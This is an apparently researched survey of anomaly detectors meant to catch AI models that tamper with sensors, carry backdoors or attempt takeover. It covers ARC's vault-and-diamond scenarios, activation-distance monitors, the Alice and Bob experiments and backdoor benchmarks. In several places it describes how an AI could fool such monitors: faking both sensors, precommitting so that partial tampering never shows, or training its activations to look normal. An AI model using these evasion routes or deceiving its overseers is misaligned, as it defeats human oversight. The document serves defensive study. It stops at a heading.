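The reply works if the decision was constant. If the model had already been telling small lies often enough in the trusted set, an explanation that assumed honesty would no longer account for nearly all of the trusted behaviour, and the detector would have to accept one that included the lying. The reply also depends on describing the model in enough detail to separate its beliefs from its decision. Filan gave the example of a person learning chess, who has to think about tempo and position for the first time but, described in general enough terms, is reasoning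 as usual. In those terms, a model that is waiting for a chance to take over is also reasoning as usual when the chance comes.

Ramana Kumar suggested another way the detector could miss a case. The explanation of why a model predicts that the diamond is safe is about the model's weights, and some circuits that normally track a lasting object may never have represented one. The explanation might then still apply after somebody has taken the diamond. Christiano replied that the detector would miss this only if every explanation that covered the trusted behaviour also covered the new case. He could not think of a concrete example and tentatively thought none existed, but he said nobody could settle the question without a satisfactory definition of an explanation.

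### Three routes to a safe-looking diamond

Christiano considers a vault in which the diamond can appear safe in three ways. Perhaps nobody tries to steal it, perhaps somebody tries and the AI system stops them, or perhaps somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no robberies, a detector can easily make the wrong distinction:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Is it really safe? | Does this occur in the trusted set? | Likely result |
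|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | Yes | Yes | Normal |
| A new defence stops the thief | Yes | No | Flagged |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | No | No | Flagged |

Christiano hoped that a detector could distinguish the defence against thieves from the tampering. He worried that it might also distinguish the defence from an ordinary day without thieves, and flag it as strongly as the tampering.

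In a more extreme case from Matolcsi, a robber builds a swarm of nanobots, a technology that never appears in the trusted set, and the swarm grabs the diamond. The protecting AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this battle and exclude tampering with the cameras.

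Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector based only on examples would probably flag the nanobots, but they disagreed with him about how often such cases would arise. He expected constant false alarms, for instance whenever a robber used a somewhat different drill, while others thought only stranger cases would cause one. He wasn't sure the disagreement meant much, since nobody had an algorithm that could settle it. An ARC researcher who replied to his *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* counted false alarms among the most serious objections.

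Xu expects fewer false alarms because models already use general methods to handle much of the novelty they meet. Suppose an AI journalist has to cover a coup unlike anything in its training. Its mechanism stays the same if it keeps describing what its cameras show, but changes if it starts inventing events or pretending that the coup never happened. Filan then asked about an AI commanding the army facing the coup, which would have to solve a kind of problem it had never considered. Xu agreed that this was a valid objection and gave his own version. If a meteor were about to hit the Earth, people would want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but they wouldn't want it to use the distraction to start a rebellion.

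### The shared cause of two sensors

New medicines present the same problem. Vaniver, another commenter on Christiano's 2022 post, pointed out that the first cure for a cancer can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but that the patient may be healthy for any reason. Similarly, a detector could ignore how the AI protected the diamond and examine only why the diamond appears on camera.

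To do this, the detector has to locate "the diamond is there" in the model's computation. Christiano and Xu propose using two sensors, such as a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, and each sensor reports it in half of the cases. If the sensors were unrelated, both would report a diamond in a quarter of cases. Instead, both report it in half, because the diamond affects both. The detector can therefore look for the shared cause that makes the sensors agree.

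Each sensor may also have faults. If each falsely reports a diamond once in 1,000 cases, independently of the other, both will do so together only once in a million. An explanation of the trusted behaviour can ignore that coincidence and lose almost nothing. For a new plan that makes both sensors report a diamond, the detector then searches for an explanation that

- accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set;
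- accounts for each sensor's report on the new input, taken separately;
- fails to account for both reports occurring together.

The detector flags the plan if an explanation meets all three conditions. Suppose the AI builds a wall to stop a robber. To account for the camera's report, an explanation must include the wall's role in keeping the diamond in place. To account for the trusted set, it must also include the diamond's effect on both sensors. Together, these imply that both sensors will report a diamond, so no explanation meets all three conditions and the detector does not flag the plan. If the AI instead interferes with each sensor, the two reports have separate causes. An explanation can include both causes and still leave out the coincidence, so the detector flags the plan.

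Xu illustrated why this matters with five levers that each cost a dollar to pull. Pulling the first three builds the wall, the fourth sets off one sensor, and the fifth sets off the other. Faking the readings costs two dollars and building the wall costs three, so a search for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will select the faked readings unless something rules them out.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the idea in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. In a version that Christiano described, two sensors are 50 rows and 50 columns apart, and in the trusted examples the second fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider passes both. Two separate gliders with the right timing would give the same readings, and the detector should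 flag that the usual shared cause is missing.

Filan objected that a capable AI that wanted both sensors to report a diamond would itself be a shared cause. Xu answered that an explanation has to describe how the AI's plan affected each sensor, not just what the AI wanted, and at that level the causes are separate again. He acknowledged that the area was confusing. His answer seems weaker if the AI puts a single fake in the vault that looks and weighs exactly like a diamond. One object then causes both reports, and the detector will catch the fake only if the explanation distinguishes the original diamond from any object with the same appearance and weight.

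Harmless improvements to the sensors are another difficulty. If people watch the cameras, an AI that keeps those people healthy or helps them talk to each other could change how often their judgements agree. Xu suggested that humans make such upgrades themselves, and gradually. If they added a sixth camera, the detector would ignore it at first, and people could use the first five to collect a new trusted set that covers all six. This would fail if every camera were replaced at once, because no trusted sensor would remain to check the new ones.

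Adding sensors alone does not solve the problem either. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a scenario in which an army of tiny machines replaces the objects in a room with fakes and imitates the result of almost any experiment. If somebody cracked an egg, the machines would simulate the sound and produce a yolk.

### Removing part of a plan

A related proposal relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look wrong. Matolcsi describes a model that predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a plan. Researchers delete some of the plan's actions and run the prediction again. If the plan was an honest defence, the AI might now leave a door unlocked, and every camera would show an empty vault, a bad but consistent result. If the plan was to tamper with two cameras, deleting half of it could leave one showing the diamond and the other showing an empty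 vault, and this disagreement would reveal the tampering.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* provides data for a simple experiment along these lines. In 3,000 of the 20,000 untrusted training programs about the vault, some measurements report a diamond and others don't. In another 2,000, the diamond is gone but all the measurements still report one. A discussion of the work, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes training a probe to distinguish the trusted examples from those with inconsistent measurements, which must involve tampering. The probe sometimes also detected complete tampering, where all the measurements agreed. This method needs examples of tampering that partly failed, which a model that always tampered successfully would not provide.

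ARC had earlier considered the more general hope that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering, and found a counterexample. An AI could commit in advance to its next 50,000 actions and install a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from them. Changing any action would then stop the tampering altogether instead of leaving it half done. A less contrived plan could be just as fragile if its later steps depended on exactly how the earlier ones turned out.

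Matolcsi objects that nobody has worked out how to delete parts of an explanation, which ARC would eventually need to do. He does support simpler experiments that delete inputs at random or add noise to a model's activations. He also objects that the number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of actions in a plan. A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets, although he expects that an efficient search could cope.

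Matolcsi's third objection is that the AI might hire people to tamper, or build another AI to do it. If researchers delete part of the hiring, the scheme may fail or succeed, but the cameras will probably still agree. As he understands it, ARC would then delete part of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the hired people will reach the second camera. But an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he doesn't know whether the cameras would still agree in a prediction that left gravity out. In a 2026 reply about AI systems that build other systems, Christiano accepted that ARC's methods can't guarantee the new system will be aligned. ARC would instead offer the builder the same techniques it offers human researchers.

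The last objection is that an outsider's tampering can make the test flag an AI that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake every camera, and the AI protects both. If researchers delete half of the AI's actions, the robber reaches half of the cameras, which then disagree with the rest, and the test flags the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The flaw is serious because an AI that guards anything valuable is likely to face this kind of attack.

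Neither repair is close to being usable. Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that ARC hadn't recently spent much time on defining goals by the causes of what people observe, because finding explanations at all was probably the main bottleneck. In the comments, he described a more direct way to use explanations, to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when a model attempts a takeover and stay low for a harmless surprise. But it would not rise for a takeover that left nothing for investigators to notice, so ARC would still need to refer to causes in that case.

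### When a flag only triggers a review

False alarms matter less if a flag leads only to a closer look. Xu described a system that starts with a list of every mechanism seen in training and flags any case that uses a different one. People inspect each flagged case and, if it is harmless, add its mechanism to the list. He thought this could catch a model that suddenly turned against people, as long as the world changed slowly enough and the AI didn't need to take actions that people couldn't understand. Christiano similarly suggests shutting down a model that behaves anomalously and retraining it on the case that raised the alarm.

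*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this kind of response for a language model. When the monitor finds an undesired mechanism, such as internal features related to explosives influencing the next words, it pauses the model's writing, records the mechanism and calls for human review. A pause does little harm when the model is answering a question, but it could do a great deal if the AI were deflecting the meteor. Christiano acknowledges that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations.

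Reviewers may also misjudge a mechanism. They can check an unfamiliar drill fairly easily, but they may not be able to tell whether a swarm of nanobots is guarding the diamond or stealing it. If they approve a harmful mechanism, it goes on the list and raises no further alarms. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that monitoring in general may fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

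## Baselines built from activation statistics

Most detectors for large models use the statistical definition of a deviation, and score each new input by how far its activations are from those on the trusted set. Researchers often take the activations at a single token, such as the last one in the prompt, at each of several layers. In Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer.

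### Distance from the trusted average

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of activations for the new input and μ is their average on the trusted set. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. With only one activation, the formula gives the number of standard deviations from the average.

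Suppose a detector tracks two activations, a and b, which both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the trusted set. Their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes

d² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

and gives very different scores to two inputs that are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense:

| Activations | Ordinary distance | d² | Mahalanobis distance |
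|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2 | 2.1 |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 15.2 / 0.19 = 80 | 8.9 |

In both cases, each activation is only two standard deviations from its average. But (2, −2) breaks the usual relationship between the two activations, and a detector that checked each one separately would miss this.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate for a large model. With 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer trusted examples than activations, it has no inverse, so the formula doesn't work. Researchers can keep only the directions in which the trusted activations vary most, or use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one. They can also ignore the correlations, but then both inputs in the table would score 2.8.

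### Neighbours and new features

A single average describes the trusted set badly if the model has several normal ways of working. Suppose an activation is close to −5 on half of the trusted inputs and close to 5 on the other half. The average is 0, so an activation of 0 has the smallest Mahalanobis distance and counts as the most normal value, although no trusted input produces an activation near 0.

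The local outlier factor avoids this by measuring how far a new input is from its nearest neighbours in the trusted set, relative to how far those neighbours are from their own. A score near 1 is normal. If trusted values close to 5 are typically 0.1 apart, a new value of 0 is about 5 away from the nearest of them and scores roughly 5 / 0.1 = 50. Where the trusted inputs are more spread out, the same gap gives a lower score. The detector has to store the trusted activations and search them for every new input.

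With sparse autoencoders, a simpler score is the number of active features that never appeared on the trusted set. Some of the autoencoders in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) have 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active on a typical input. If 12 of those 100 were new, the input would score 12, and a reviewer could look up what those 12 usually respond to. The score can't detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. It also depends on the size of the trusted set, because many harmless features won't appear in a small one.

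### Earlier monitors for image networks

Engineers were building monitors like these before anyone proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) designed one to warn an automated car when its image classifier was making a decision unlike any in its training. They ran the training images through the trained network and, for each image it classified correctly, recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off. In use, the monitor raised a warning if a new image produced a pattern not recorded for the class the network had chosen.

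The monitor could also accept patterns that differed from a recorded one in a few neurons. Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 neurons in a network that recognised handwritten digits, so allowing up to two differences made each recorded pattern cover 821 patterns. This reduced the warnings from 7.66% of test images to 0.6%. The share of warnings that coincided with a wrong answer rose from 11% to 32%, but these figures imply that the share of wrong answers the monitor caught fell from about 69% to 16%.

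Cheng and colleagues point out that the monitor warns only when a pattern is missing from the record. This makes it easier to certify than a statistical monitor, but a new pattern does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. Their storage method could handle only about 200 neurons in practice, so they had to select the most influential ones in larger layers.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also covers monitors that record each neuron's minimum and maximum. Like on/off records, these ranges lose the information that made (2, −2) stand out. A range monitor would accept the pair if each activation sometimes reaches 2 and sometimes −2. An on/off monitor would accept it too, because two activations with a correlation of 0.9 still have opposite signs about 14% of the time, mostly when both are close to 0.

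In *NIC*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea of an invariant, a condition that holds whenever a program runs normally. Since networks vary from run to run, their invariants were probability distributions learned from normal inputs. Some described the activations within one layer, and others how the active neurons in one layer lead to those in the next. They tested the method on images altered to cause mistakes, using 11 kinds of alteration and 13 models. It detected over 90% of the altered images, with false positive rates below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet, a very large photo collection.

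Invariants between layers come closer to describing a mechanism than statistics for individual layers do, because a run could have ordinary activations in each layer but an unusual relationship between layers. Recent monitors for language models also use changes from layer to layer, but most tests of whether activation statistics can reveal a changed mechanism use simpler scores.

### The Alice and Bob experiments

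The most direct test on language models uses quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and by a flawed rule for Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right, and Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. Bob therefore accepts "34 + 25 = 69", which Alice rejects, but both reject "34 + 25 = 62". In another task, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never".

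The first results, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, looked very good, with an average AUROC of 0.95. The paper trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answer, combined the probes' outputs into one vector, and calculated that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the average for trusted examples.

The fixed names had made detection too easy. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so any part of the activations that represented the name would hardly have varied on the trusted set. If such an activation had a standard deviation of 0.01 there and the name Bob moved it by 0.5, the shift would be 50 standard deviations. That is enough for a detector that had never seen the name Bob to flag the prompt, even if the model answered in the same way. The detector did significantly worse when the names varied, although EleutherAI had expected the probes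 to be fairly insensitive to names because a good predictor of the answer should ignore them.

Johnston and colleagues therefore made the test harder. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each task. The trusted set contained Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, under four Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones.

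They tried several kinds of information and several scores. Besides activations, they used attribution patching to estimate how much the answer would change if they ablated each attention head, and how much the accuracy of a probe that predicts the answer would change. The average AUROCs for online detectors, which see only the trusted set in advance, were:

| Information | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
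|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder features | Number of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Effects on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

The Mahalanobis distance had scored higher on Mistral's activations in EleutherAI's interim results. The best offline detector, which could also use the unlabelled test cases, averaged 0.791 on Llama, well below its result on Mistral.

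Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements averaged 0.642. The other method measured how much the model's answer shifted when the prompt suggested that the answer was "no", and it scored 0.506, little better than guessing.

### Why the averages mislead

Few individual tasks looked like these averages. The detectors could separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly in arithmetic, but were often close to guessing elsewhere:

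| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524* | 0.583* |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529* | 0.558* |
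| Positive or negative reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415* | 0.572* |

\* Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the test questions.

The results with an asterisk are little evidence of how well the detectors work, because there was no change in behaviour to detect. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and reviews, and the detectors still did badly. The population task had the added difficulty that the correct answer was "true" for all of Alice's easy questions and none of her hard ones. That can't fully explain the failure, since detectors on Mistral did well with the same questions.

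An operator would usually get only the performance in the "average" columns, because picking the best detector for a task requires labelled anomalies and no single choice was best everywhere. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the methods might be useful for low-stakes applications, but that high-stakes ones would probably need better detectors and better tests. They also suggested that models trained on more text might be harder to monitor, since Llama is the more capable of the two, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

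The detectors also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor on the same activations, and at 0.99 with those from the count of new autoencoder features. Most activation detectors therefore seem to draw the same distinctions, so running three of them would not give an operator three independent checks. The correlation with a detector based on effects on the answer was lower, at 0.60. That detector sometimes did better than guessing where the activation detectors failed completely, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve overall results.

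One reason for the agreement is that all these scores depend on how far apart the two ways of answering are in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each character. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Nobody could calculate S in advance for an unknown anomaly, because it requires examples of Bob's behaviour.

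How well detectors separate two cases doesn't necessarily reflect how much the model's behaviour changes. On modular addition, Mistral's answers changed only slightly between Alice and Bob, yet the detectors separated the two very well. They may have detected a difference in how the model represented the characters rather than in how it did the arithmetic. On reviews, the model's behaviour changed a great deal, but online detectors performed poorly. The best offline detector reached 0.975 on Mistral's reviews after combining the layers, so the activations did contain the difference, but the trusted set wasn't enough to locate it.

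### Tests on backdoors and unsafe text

Activation baselines usually work better for detecting backdoors, although the headline figures need careful reading. In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) tested models that write harmful text when the prompt contains a trigger. They trained four kinds of detector on harmless runs. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other three compressed the model's internal values, reconstructed them, and measured the error. The combined system raised an alarm if any of the four did. The 96% accuracy they report is the share of harmful cases the system caught, so it doesn't account for false alarms.

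The AUROCs were much lower. On Llama 3 8B, the combined system caught every harmful case when it used activations, but its AUROC was only 0.66, compared with 0.89 for the Mahalanobis distance alone. If the system gives only a yes-or-no answer, catching every harmful case with an AUROC of 0.66 implies that it also flagged 68% of normal cases. False alarms accumulate under any rule that flags a case when at least one detector does. Four independent detectors that each flag 5% of normal cases would together flag about 19%.

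Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a monitor that needs only 200 trusted examples. It works in four steps:

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activations from those of the next layer.
2. For each layer, calculate the Mahalanobis distance of this change from its trusted average, ignoring correlations between activations.
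3. Treat the resulting distances, one for each layer, as a new list of numbers and calculate its Mahalanobis distance, this time with correlations and shrinkage.
4. If the result is above a threshold set on the trusted examples, return a safe standard reply instead of the model's answer.

The second distance combines only 28 to 48 numbers, depending on the model, so 200 examples are enough to estimate how the layers vary together. Using all the layers matters because the layer that best revealed a backdoor ranged from the third to the forty-fifth. The monitor slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

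Min and colleagues tested it on 56 combinations of model, task and backdoor. On average, between 0.7% and 4.2% of prompts with a trigger got past it, depending on the model. It also blocked 12.5% to 15.7% of normal prompts, although they had set the threshold to block 10%.

Those averages leave out two combinations in which about 77% of triggered prompts got past the monitor. In both, the model also showed the bad behaviour on prompts without a trigger, so the trusted set contained that behaviour and the monitor learned it as normal.

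A trigger may also raise the score by making the prompt unusual. In models without a backdoor, the monitor flagged every test document into which researchers had inserted an instruction to do an unrelated task. Catching such documents is useful, but it means that a high score on a triggered prompt isn't by itself evidence of a separate mechanism. Running the same prompts through a model without the backdoor would help distinguish the two explanations. Because the monitor checks only the prompt, it also can't detect a mechanism that first appears while the model is writing its answer.

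Chen and colleagues tested detectors on a different problem, recognising unsafe text after seeing only safe examples. They used six language models and about 206,000 safe examples for each. Across the five larger models, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.893. They also developed a method that groups safe examples with similar autoencoder features, then measures a new input's distance from the nearest group using only the features that are most often active. This method averaged 0.904, and a more elaborate version averaged 0.909.

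These small gains agree with Johnston and colleagues' finding that different activation detectors detect much the same things. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples did much better, with AUROCs from 0.972 to 0.993. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected at least 90% of the unsafe cases on each of the larger models, while the Mahalanobis distance detected between 41% and 64%. The labels gave the probe an advantage, and it might do worse on a new kind of harm. Neither result measures whether the mechanism changed, because a model can write unsafe text with the same mechanisms it uses for other text.

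Training can also make a model's activations look normal while it behaves badly, so a low anomaly score doesn't prove that the model is using its usual mechanism.

### Directions that do not matter

Neyman's objection that outlier detectors treat every direction as equally important becomes more serious in large models. Most directions will have nothing to do with a particular anomaly, and their ordinary variation can hide it. Suppose an anomaly moves one activation by four standard deviations. A detector that tracked only that activation would easily catch the change. If it tracks 100 unrelated activations, the squared distance on normal inputs averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The anomaly adds 16, little more than one standard deviation. With 4,096 activations, the standard deviation is about 90, so the anomaly adds less than a fifth of one.

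Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured this problem in image classifiers. When they computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that best separated ordinary images from a particular set of unfamiliar ones, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set made the detector worse on others. This is a serious difficulty for a monitor that must catch anomalies nobody has seen.

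They argue more broadly that these detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, not whether it comes from an unfamiliar source. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. This might be the right result for a monitor of mechanisms, since the network may be processing a dog exactly as it processes a cat.

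Weighting each part of the network by its effect on the answer is an obvious remedy for irrelevant directions. It helped a great deal in the Alice and Bob task where Mistral judged whether sentences contradicted each other. The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.549 across layers, while the local outlier factor on estimated effects averaged 0.825 and reached 0.957 with the layers combined. But on Llama, detectors based on effects did worse overall than those based on activations, so the remedy isn't reliable. Keenan and colleagues use influence functions instead of activation distances.

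Results also depend on the network's architecture. *CORE* (2026) compares several families of detectors for image classifiers and finds that the performance of feature-based detectors, including those that use distances, varies most between transformers and convolutional networks. Good results on one kind of model are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

### Unfamiliar topics

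Harmless inputs on new topics also produce unusual activations. In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's middle-layer activations for the population task, for example, the direction with the most variation separated Alice's answers from Bob's. The next direction largely separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones, and may have tracked the size of the city. A detector should respond to the first direction and ignore the second, but a trusted set of easy questions provides no information about which to ignore.

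Chen and colleagues measured the effect on their own detector by adding two kinds of harmless text that were absent from its training data. One consisted of questions about how an everyday description continues, and the other of ordinary requests for help. The table gives the detector's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe text:

| Model | Original test | With unfamiliar harmless text | After calibration |
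|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 | 0.986 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 | 0.962 |

On three of the models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the detector tended to rate safe text as more suspicious than unsafe text. Qwen3's detector seemed excellent in the original test but did worse than guessing after the topic changed.

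The last column shows that a small amount of labelled data can fix this. Unsafe text and unfamiliar harmless text tended to fall into different groups of autoencoder features, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the score separately for each group, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The false positive rate, which had been as high as 92%, fell to 4.1% or less. However, the detector now needs examples of the unsafe text it is meant to catch. The adjustment also used samples from the two harmless topics in the test, so harmless text on a third topic could raise the false positive rate again.

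Min and colleagues found a similar limit. Their 200 trusted examples have to come from the kind of work the model will do. A baseline built from general instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code. A company whose model does one narrow job could easily collect suitable examples. A general-purpose assistant would need many baselines and a way to choose between them, and a request that fitted none of them would still look anomalous.

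Another approach is to predict what the activations should be for each input, instead of comparing every input with one fixed distribution. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small collection of harmless text. They then run both models on each new prompt and use the remaining difference between their activations as the score.

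A public model trained to imitate the suspect model on harmless text learns its ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour, because the text is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found large differences between the two models both on prompts containing a trigger and on prompts with a related meaning, which could help an investigator who doesn't know the exact trigger. In principle, this method should cope better with new topics, because the public model can process them too and may still match the suspect. But it requires a suitable public model that doesn't share the hidden behaviour, and monitoring live requests would require running a second model on each one.

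## Baselines built from circuits, influence and weights

Activation statistics show how far a run's activations are from those of trusted runs, but not how the network computed its output. Several newer detectors compare the computation more directly by examining which weights an output depends on, which components pass information to which, or how strongly a run uses something that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) added.

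### Outputs that move together

The method of Keenan and colleagues, which compares new inputs with trusted examples by slightly altering the weights, has six steps:

1. Divide the trusted examples into a guide set, which steers the changes to the weights, and a comparison set.
2. Record the answer that the unaltered model gives to each comparison example and each new input.
3. Change the weights slightly. Each change combines a step that improves performance on the guide set, a pull back towards the original weights, and random noise.
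4. Measure the loss on every comparison example and new input, treating the recorded answer as the correct one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually 1,000 or 2,000 times, so that each input has a long series of losses.
6. Correlate the new input's series with that of each comparison example, combine the correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

As an illustration, suppose an image classifier answers "airplane" for three pictures, and one of them is a dog with a trigger pattern in the corner. After four changes to the weights, the losses might be:

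| Picture | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | – |
| New aeroplane | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Dog with the trigger | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

Changes to the model that raise its loss on the trusted aeroplane also raise its loss on the new one. Its loss on the dog changes too, but independently of its loss on the trusted aeroplane. The final score is the average of the correlations or, for image classifiers, the average for the class that correlates best.

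One version replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient:

2 cov(z, x) / [var(z) + var(x) + (mean(z) − mean(x))²]

where z and x are the series of losses on a trusted example and on the new input. This also falls when the two series differ in size. For the new aeroplane in the table it is 0.58 instead of 0.99. Keenan and colleagues tried it because the loss on triggered inputs tends to rise more sharply when the weights change, and an ordinary correlation ignores that.

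### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work in terms of directions, which are ways of changing many weights together in fixed proportions. A direction is sharp if a small move along it makes the model much worse on the trusted examples, and flat if the move makes little difference. A backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary performance intact, or standard tests would reveal it. They argue that a backdoor must therefore depend mostly on flat directions, while ordinary predictions depend on sharp ones.

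The covariance between the losses on two inputs is then approximately

Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢ′ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the rates at which the two losses change along direction i, and λᵢ is the sharpness of that direction. The settings β and γ control how far the weights wander. Suppose there are only two directions, one sharp and one flat. If the rates are (3, 0) for a trusted input and (2, 0) for a normal new one, the product for the sharp direction is 6 and the losses move together. If a triggered input has rates of (0, 4), both products are 0.

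Real inputs don't separate this cleanly, so Keenan and colleagues derived a condition for detection, R²A > 1, that allows some overlap. R measures how much more the trusted inputs overlap with normal inputs than with anomalous ones, and A measures how much more the anomalous inputs depend on flat directions. They checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the sharpness of every direction. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared rates of change on normal inputs, while it took 1,605 to reach 90% on triggered inputs. R²A was 1.15, just above the threshold. The derivation assumes that the network has a well-behaved minimum, which large networks don't have, so Keenan and colleagues offer the condition as geometric intuition for those networks.

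### Backdoors in image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues ran the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. They report a defence effectiveness rating instead of AUROC:

rating = (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one can score 1.0. For example, a defence that cuts an attack's success from 98% to 8% and normal accuracy from 93% to 89% scores (1 + 0.90 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.93. The table gives average ratings for classifiers whose makers had put the trigger in 5% of the training images:

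| Images | Plain average | Best class | Concordance | Best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Traffic signs | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 kinds) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 combinations of attack and dataset | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.833 |

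The concordance version did best overall, but each version came first on at least one dataset, and the wrong choice could lower the rating substantially. On one attack against the traffic-sign classifier, the plain average scored 0.996 and the best-class version 0.704. An offline detector, which could also compare the new images with one another, averaged 0.972. The ratings are somewhat optimistic for every method that produces a score, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which an operator who has never seen the trigger couldn't do.

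When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the best online version averaged 0.63 and the best earlier defence 0.59. A defence that stopped about a quarter of all triggered images without reducing accuracy would be rated 0.63. Some of these backdoors may hardly have worked even without a defence, and stopping an attack that already fails doesn't raise the rating. Even so, a real model could plausibly contain a weakly learned mechanism, and the method achieved little in this test.

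### Backdoors in language models

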